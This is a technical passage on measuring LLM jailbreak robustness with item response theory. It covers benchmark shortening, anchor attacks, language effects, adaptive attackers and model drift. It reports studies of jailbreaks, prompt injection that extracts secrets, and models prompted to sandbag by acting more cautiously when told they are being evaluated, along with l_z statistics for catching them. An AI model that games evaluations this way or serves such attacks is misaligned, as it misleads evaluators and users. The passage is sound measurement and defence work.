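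Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks in June 2026. They held out ten models at a time and measured how well a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of those ten. The table shows the smallest number of prompts at which the adaptive test reached a rank correlation of 0.90 in their trials, and how well the same number of random prompts did. The adaptive test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row gives the figures from the point where they stopped.

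| Benchmark | All prompts | Prompts used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Wherever the adaptive test reached 0.90, it used at least 80% fewer prompts than the full benchmark, and on AIR-Bench it used 99.9% fewer. But much of this reduction is possible because the benchmarks are longer than necessary. On AIR-Bench, 38 random prompts reached 0.93, which is already a 99.3% reduction. On HarmBench, random prompts did slightly better than adaptive ones, and on SafetyBench about 556 random prompts reached 0.90.

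A rank correlation of 0.90 among ten models is also a fairly loose standard. If the short test swapped first and second place, third and fourth, and so on down the list, the correlation would still be 0.94. A correlation of 0.90 is good enough to tell the most robust models from the least robust, but not to choose between two close candidates.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly measured how accurately short tests estimated the full benchmark score. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen prompts gave 18–34% less error than ten random ones, and cost 97–99% less than the full benchmarks. With 25 prompts, the advantage fell to 4–21%. With 50, random selection did as well or better on five of their eight benchmarks.

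Random selection catches up partly because a benchmark has a limited number of highly discriminating prompts. The adaptive test uses them first, while a larger random sample picks up more of them by chance. A random sample also represents the whole benchmark, so its average approaches the full score whether or not the IRT model is right.

Before shortening a test, a team should decide what its score should measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged all eight benchmarks into one score, although OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering and most of the others reward refusing. With 25 random prompts, the correlation with the full ranking was 0.65. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard's scoring so that it also rewarded refusing raised the correlation to 0.82, a bigger gain than any method of choosing prompts achieved.

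Short tests are best suited to repeated checks, such as testing every new version of a model. They can't replace the search for new attacks, because they use only attacks that already have parameters.

### Linking one round of testing to the next

Red teams often want to know whether this year's models are more robust than last year's. If they fit each year's data separately and set the average θ to zero both times, the average model will appear equally robust in both years. To put the two years on one scale, they need anchor attacks, which they run unchanged in both years.

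Under the Rasch model, the link is a single shift. The table shows four anchors.

| Anchor | b in round 1 | b in round 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −1.6 | 2.6 |

The first three anchors each give a shift of about 0.6, so a model with θ = 1.2 in round 2 would have θ = 1.8 on the round 1 scale. The fourth has become much easier to resist than the others, perhaps because developers trained against it. Including it would raise the shift to 1.1 and make every new model look 0.5 units more robust. With a 2PL, the unit can change as well as the origin, so the team also has to rescale the θ values, for example by comparing the spread of the anchors' difficulties in each round.

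The number of anchors matters because each estimate of b is uncertain. With 13 models in each round, the standard error of one anchor's difference is at least 0.78. Averaging 20 good anchors reduces it to about 0.17.

Using the same attack method on several models doesn't guarantee shared prompts that can serve as anchors. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with four families of attack, but tested Fable 5.1 with only two of them. The study therefore compared all three models on those two families, where the ASR was 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. This is fairer than comparing overall rates, because one of the families not used on Fable 5.1 almost never worked on the other two models and would have lowered their averages. But one of the shared methods adapts its prompts to each target,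 so those prompts can't serve as anchors.

Choosing anchors is hard because we can only measure a shift in an attack's parameters relative to other attacks. Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem when linking languages. They kept prompts that models answered safely between 5% and 95% of the time, tested whether each prompt's parameters differed between English and every other language, and chose the 40 that differed least as anchors. To check the method, they simulated data in which they knew which prompts had shifted. The table shows the share of chosen anchors that had shifted.

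| Prompts that shifted | Equal shifts in both directions | All shifts in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

When half the prompts had shifted in the same direction, the method did worse than choosing anchors at random. Such shifts are likely in red teaming, because developers train their models against known attacks, which makes many of those attacks easier to resist at the same time. A team can't distinguish this from a general rise in robustness using the anchors alone. It helps to keep some anchors private and to rerun a few open models from the earlier round, because their robustness stays the same as long as their weights do.

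### Attacks that are harder for some groups

A gap in ASR between groups isn't enough to show differential item functioning (DIF), because it could mean only that one group is more robust. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations by adding terms for language to the 2PL:

P(resist) = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]).

Here δ is how much more or less robust a model is in a given language than in English, γ is how much harder that language makes prompts in general, and τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in that language. Only τ is DIF for a particular prompt. All three are zero in English.

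For instance, if a prompt has a = 1 and b = 0, and a model has θ = 1 and δ = 0, the model resists the English version 73% of the time. In a language with γ = 0.3, the rate falls to 67%, or to 21% if the prompt also has τ = 2 in that language.

Zhang and colleagues expected models to be least safe in languages with little training data, and many GPT models were least safe in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones. For the Grok models, the attack success rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Some of the 22 are the same model at different sampling settings, but six of 16 models still failed most often in English when Zhang and colleagues used one setting per model. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations did so. An average over all the models would have hidden the opposite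 effects of language on different model families.

Those differences belong to models, so they appear in δ. The largest values of τ pointed to faulty prompts. In Swahili, Bengali, Thai and Javanese, the prompt with the highest τ asked how to hot-wire a car, but the Bengali translation asked how to warm one up, so answering it did not mean the attack had succeeded. Native speakers found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with extreme values of τ. The judge may have caused some of the other extreme values. Three judges disagreed on 17.7% of the prompts with the 100 largest gaps, compared with 9.8% of the others.

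Bad translations explain some extreme values of τ, but translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the overall variation. A large τ is best treated as a reason to read the prompt and responses.

The same analysis works for other conditions, such as different system prompts. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested three attacks on seven models and found that the context already in place before an attack could greatly raise or lower the ASR. If context changed every attack's log-odds of success by the same amount, a single shift in θ would describe the effect. If it helped some attacks and hindered others, those attacks would show DIF.

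### Explaining difficulty

Difficulty estimates show which attacks are strong. To learn why, a red team can regress b on features of the attacks:

b = baseline + effect of attack type + effect of harmful goal + residual.

If a plain request about weapons has b = −2 and role-play adds 1.5, the regression predicts b = −0.5 for a role-play request about weapons. An actual value of 1 would leave a residual of 1.5, which would suggest that role-play works unusually well for weapons. Chang and colleagues compared jailbreak templates across training runs and found that such combinations can matter a lot.

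The team should apply every type of attack to every goal. If red-teamers save their best methods for the goals that models refuse most firmly, the regression may not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the goal. The team must also allow for noise in the estimates of b. With 13 models, the error variance of each estimate is at least 0.3, so if the estimates have a variance of 1, even a perfect set of features could explain only about 70% of that variance. Putting the features directly into the item response model handles this noise better than a separate regression, and it also predicts the difficulty of untried attacks.

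Zhang and colleagues ran a similar regression on τ and found that language and type of harm explained only 8.2% of the variation, so most of the variation was specific to individual prompts. They also report that physical crimes such as theft had especially large gaps. Among the 100 largest values of τ, the 18 for theft averaged 4.02, compared with about 2 for discrimination or self-harm.

But at least eight of those 18 values come from the hot-wiring prompt in different languages. We calculate from the published values that the average for theft falls to about 2.1 without those eight, so a single prompt accounts for nearly all of theft's apparent difference.

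### Auditing a model's pattern of results

Person-fit statistics measure how plausible a model's pattern of results is, given its θ. Suppose a model with θ = 0 faces four attacks, with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Under the Rasch model, it has a 41% chance of resisting only the two weakest attacks and a 0.1% chance of resisting only the two strongest. The model resists two of the four attacks in both cases, so the ASR and θ are the same, but the second pattern should make an analyst suspicious.

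The usual statistic, l_z, compares the log-likelihood of the pattern, l, with its expected value:

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l.

In this example, l_z is 0.9 for the likely pattern and −4.5 for the unlikely one.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for sandbagging, which usually means deliberately underperforming on a test. In their experiments, a model instead hid its normal behaviour by acting more cautiously. A system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some prompts asked for this caution on every request (uniform sandbagging), while others asked for it only on the type of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared (selective sandbagging).

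They set the threshold so that 10% of 171 normal models would raise a false alarm. A second test estimated θ from 40 prompts and compared it with the model's earlier θ.

| Where the model was more cautious | Flagged by l_z |
|---|---|
| Its weakest type of harm | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every request | 35% |

Uniform caution is hard to detect from the pattern because it resembles the behaviour of a more robust model. But it raised θ by a median of 1.69, and the second test detected 84% of those runs. Using both tests, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detected 94–97% of runs of each kind.

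These models followed an instruction in a prompt. A model trained to avoid detection could be harder to catch, because it could choose a θ and fail on the attacks that a model with that θ would be expected to fail on. False alarms are also a problem when sandbagging is rare. If 5% of models sandbag and the l_z test catches 90% of them, only about a third of the flagged models will be sandbagging. The others might have an unusual but genuine weakness, or the judge might have made mistakes on one type of response.

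An auditor that has kept a model's earlier results for each prompt can also check whether a provider has changed the model behind a name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new results from 16 hosted models on 500 prompts each and correctly matched 13 of 14 distinct models to their earlier records. The other two appeared to be the same model under two names. To tell whether a model has changed, the auditor needs to know how often an unchanged model's results differ when the same prompts are repeated. This rate was 2.8% with one judge and 25% with another.

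### What to report with a fit

θ and b depend on the whole testing procedure, as do the ASRs that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, so anyone publishing a fit should describe the procedure.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The models, their families and their settings | Several settings of one model are not independent evidence |
| The source of the attacks, and which models faced them | θ and b depend on the attacks and models in the table |
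| The system prompt and earlier context | The same attack can work in one context and fail in another |
| The number of tries and the counting rule | Counting any success in ten tries raises b |
| The judge's error rates for each model | Different errors can reverse a ranking |
| The IRT model, its priors, and the origin and unit of the scale | Readers can't compare values of θ without them |
| Intervals for θ, a and b | The values for attacks are often very uncertain |
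| Predictions of hidden results, compared with simple averages | A close fit to the original data proves little |
| Tests for further traits, and results by type of attack | One θ can hide a severe weakness |

Even a well-documented θ isn't a probability of harm. A model with θ = 2 has a 12% chance of falling to an attack with b = 0. If an attacker tries 20 different attacks of that difficulty and the results are independent given θ, the chance that at least one works is 92%. Whether anyone is harmed also depends on how many people try, what they want, and whether the model's output is useful to them. A model with a lower θ could do less harm than a more robust one if it has no access to email or payments.

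Naming a factor also doesn't establish what causes it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe names such as "refusal strictness" as summaries of which benchmarks go together, and caution that they are not necessarily validated concepts. To test a name such as "resistance to role-play", a red team could write the same requests with and without role-play, keep the length and the judge the same, and check whether the new results match what the factor predicts.

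## How estimates change when attackers adapt and models are updated

An attacker whose prompt fails can revise it and try again, and a developer who sees a prompt succeed can train the model to resist it. The fitted parameters don't account for either change, because each attack's difficulty b and each model's robustness θ are treated as fixed.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who keep trying

A fixed set of attacks tests whether a model resists prompts that people wrote earlier, usually for other models. An adaptive attacker keeps revising the prompt based on the model's responses until something works. The two kinds of test can give very different results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. When the attacks were adapted to each defence, the success rate rose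 above 90% for most of the defences.

For one defence, MetaSecAlign, the ASR rose from 2% to 96%, or about 7 units on the logistic scale. Part of this increase comes from how success is counted, because an adaptive search makes many tries and needs only one to succeed. But Nasr and colleagues warn that defences with near-zero ASRs on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks, so even a ranking of defences based on fixed attacks may not hold.

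An adaptive ASR also depends on the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested MetaSecAlign and two other defences from the same group, PIGuard and MELON, and its adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached 96% on MetaSecAlign, 71% on PIGuard and 76% on MELON, or 95% on MELON when the attacker knew how it worked.

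The attacker's persistence also matters. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer to do so, so the three models differed only in the number of rounds they lasted. The only defence that held, ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

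In the earlier model of tailored attacks, an attack had an extra advantage, t, against the model it was written for. An adaptive attacker keeps increasing t, perhaps faster against some models than others. Of two models with the same θ on fixed attacks, one could therefore fail after ten rounds of adaptation and the other after a hundred.

### Adding the attacker's skill

One way to include the attacker is to replace the attack's difficulty with the attacker's skill, φ (phi):

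P(success) = σ(φ − θ).

This is the Rasch model with attackers as the rows of the table. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) explains that chatbot leaderboards use the same formula for the chance that one model's answer beats another's. A leaderboard gives each model one strength, but here a model needs separate values for attacking and defending.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this idea on more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the attackers' safety training so the attackers wouldn't refuse to take part. For each of 50 harmful requests, the attacker had up to 25 tries with each of up to four methods, and one successful try counted as success on that request. For each pair, they kept the ASR of the most successful method.

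They didn't estimate φ and θ from the results. Instead they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, as a stand-in for both. The capability gap is the log-odds of the attacker's score minus the log-odds of the target's. Their median fitted relation is

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
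| 60% | 80% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | 60% | 0.98 | 71% |

This would match the Rasch form if every target had the same slope, but the slopes ranged from 0.92 for o3-mini to 2.31 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. One extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by 2.5 against o3-mini and by 10 against Qwen2.5-1.5B. The results are closer to the reversed 2PL, in which each target has its own discrimination parameter.

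Test scores are also a poor proxy for robustness. When attacker and target are equally capable, the individual fits predict an ASR of 2% for Llama-2-7B and 95% for Qwen2.5-32B. Panfilov and colleagues treat Llama-2-7B and three other early Llama models as outliers and exclude them from the median relation. Without those four, the published slopes and intercepts have medians of 1.45 and 1.23, which would give an ASR of 77% for equally capable models, not 31%. The curve's level is therefore doubtful, although every fitted slope is positive.

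Panfilov and colleagues use the median relation to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. They hold the human's score fixed at 89.8%, but real red-teamers learn and share what they find. In a comparison by Nasr and colleagues on selected scenarios, human participants collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

The same relation implies that a model can become easier to break without changing. If the best available attacker's score rises from 50% to 70%, the odds of success rise about fourfold. The target's θ stays the same, but its old ASR is out of date.

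### Counting tries and computation

If an attacker gets ten tries, a model broken on the first try and one broken on the tenth both count as failures. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) distinguish such models by measuring how much computation an attack takes. They ran three attacks with up to ten queries per request, using ten models in all, and plotted the share of requests that had succeeded against the average computation spent. Their main summary measure is C₅₀, the amount of computation at which half the requests have succeeded.

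C₅₀ is a halfway point, like b in the Rasch model. If success followed a logistic curve in the logarithm of computation, C, we could write

P(success) = σ(s(log C − log C₅₀)).

Here log C would act as the attacker's skill, log C₅₀ as the model's robustness, and s as the discrimination. Ehghaghi and colleagues read C₅₀ off the measured curve rather than fitting this formula, so the curves for two models can have different slopes and can cross.

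Tries have a similar relation to the Rasch form. If each try succeeds with the same chance p, the chance P of at least one success in K tries satisfies

log(−log(1 − P)) = log K + log(−log(1 − p)).

Effort and the chance of success per try, p, add together as φ and −θ do, although the S-shaped curve is slightly different. An attacker needs 14 tries for an even chance of success if p is 5%, and 139 if p is 0.5%. In practice, p is rarely constant. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that 247 of one method's 477 successes against Fable 5 came at its first step. Easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain, so extrapolating from the first few tries overestimates what later tries will achieve.

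The comparison between Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, a version with extra safety training, is the most directly relevant to the single scale. The three attacks were GCG, which optimises a string of characters; PAIR, in which another model rewrites the prompt; and a set of ready-made templates. C₅₀ is in trillions of operations.

| Attack | ASR, original | ASR, SafeRL | C₅₀, original | C₅₀, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
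| GCG | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

Safety training helped against PAIR and, slightly, against templates, but made GCG more effective. This doesn't fit a single scale, on which one of the two models should be more robust against all three attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training used natural-language prompts, which could explain why it didn't help against GCG but not why it made GCG more effective. GCG also generated new strings for each model, so running the same strings on both would show whether SafeRL is weaker against optimised strings in general or just easier to optimise against.

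Measuring attack difficulty by computation can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. C₅₀ for GCG was twenty times higher for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters than for the one with 0.5 billion. GCG runs the target many times at every step, so much of that increase comes from the extra computation needed to run a larger model.

Other studies measure the attacker's effort or spending differently. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the ASR, so an attacker who spends 20 tries per request and succeeds on 10% of them needs 200 tries per success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend before finding a prompt that works on a set share of the requests in a category. Neither figure can replace b, which doesn't measure the attacker's effort.

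### Patches and silent updates

Training a model against known attacks makes those attacks easier for that model to resist, but not for other models. Suppose a model with θ = 0 faces 100 attacks with b = 0, and half succeed. Its developer trains it against the 40 of them that are public, which lowers their difficulty by 4 units for this model. The ASR falls to 31%. An analyst who refits θ with the old difficulties will get 0.8, but a new attack with b = 0 will still succeed half the time.

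*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers sometimes update a model's weights, safety policies or serving software without notice, while customers keep using the same name and address. It cites a 2023 study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% in three months with no change of version.

Updates don't always make models more cautious. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer releases and found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often. Refusals fell only slightly for Pixtral models and rose slightly for Qwen. Because the changes differ between model families, a red team can't correct for them by adding the same number to every model's θ.

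A stable θ doesn't prove that a model is unchanged either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 8,911 pairs of models and found 41 that a 40-item test could not distinguish by ability on any of their benchmarks. In a typical one of these pairs, the two models still gave different results on 1,052 of about 5,000 items. If a provider swapped one for the other, θ would barely change, but many individual attacks would start or stop working.

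### System prompts, personas and dates

A model's robustness can change even when its weights don't. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) kept each attack's text fixed and changed only the system prompt. The baseline attack success rate was 14%. With 15 role prompts that users had shared online, it ranged from 4% ("Performance Engineer") to 64% ("Philosophy Tutor").

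The baseline matches the study's figure for Llama-2-13B under one attack on 50 requests. The increase is far too large to be due to chance. The decrease is only from seven successes to two, so it is much less certain.

The study also gave seven models five personas based on personality traits. A conscientious persona raised the ASR against Llama-2-7B by 56 points for one attack and 4 for another but didn't change it for a third, a pattern that a single shift in θ can't easily explain. An extraverted persona raised the ASR of the first attack from 2% to 16% on Llama-2-7B but lowered it from 90% to 38% on Llama-3.1-8B.

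The wording of a persona also affected attack success. On Llama-2-13B, an agreeable persona gave an attack success rate of 6%, below the 14% baseline, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18%. A red team that tests only one wording could therefore be wrong about whether the persona raises or lowers the success rate.

The date in the system prompt can also affect whether a jailbreak works. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) took 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B under one date and reran them under others. Switching to a different plausible date caused up to 32% of the reproduced successes to fail. The test left out prompts that had failed under the first date and might have worked under another, so the 32% doesn't measure a fall in overall ASR. No plausible date significantly changed the refusal rate for ordinary safe requests.

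### Keeping estimates current

Every θ and b should have a date, and the report on a fit should also give any date in the system prompt. An adaptive ASR also needs a description of the attacker. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes attackers who don't adapt, those who get up to ten rounds of feedback, and those who reuse attacks developed on another agent without querying the target. As an anchor for adaptive tests, a red team can rerun an automated attacker on each new release, keeping its model, settings and budget the same.

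For fixed attacks, private anchors don't stay private, because a provider can see whatever a red team sends to its hosted models. The team should hold some anchors back for later rounds.

To detect drift, *RADE* (2026) recommends rerunning a permanent set of requests, plus a fresh set, after each update and calculating the share of outcomes that changed. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks stop working and 10 others start. The ASR and the Rasch θ stay the same, but 20% of the outcomes have changed. The team should compare that share with the usual change between repeat runs. If 18 attacks stop working and two start, θ has probably risen, and the team should refit θ and check whether the gain also appears on the private anchors. With 100 attacks whose difficulty is near the model's θ, a change in θ needs to be about 0.55 units to be distinguishable from chance.

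When system prompts vary, analysts can adapt Zhang and colleagues' language formula, but the persona results suggest that some combinations of model, attack and prompt will need their own terms. If there is too little data to estimate those terms, it is safer to report each condition separately, including the worst one.

| What changes | What still holds | What needs new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers revise their prompts | Comparisons on the recorded attacks | Success rates and rankings against persistent attackers |
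| Attackers become more skilled | The order of the targets, if their slopes are equal | Every target's ASR |
| A developer patches public attacks | The attacks' difficulty for other, unchanged models | The patched model's θ |
| A provider updates a model silently | Estimates for the old version | Any claim about the current one |
| The system prompt changes | Results under the prompts tested | θ and attack rankings under the new prompt |

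After any of these changes, the ratio between two models' transfer rates still equals the inverse ratio of their ASRs, provided both models face the same attacks under the new conditions. However, the overlap between their weaknesses can change. If a developer patches every attack in the table that beat model A, transfer from model B to A falls to zero on those attacks, even if the models still share undiscovered weaknesses.
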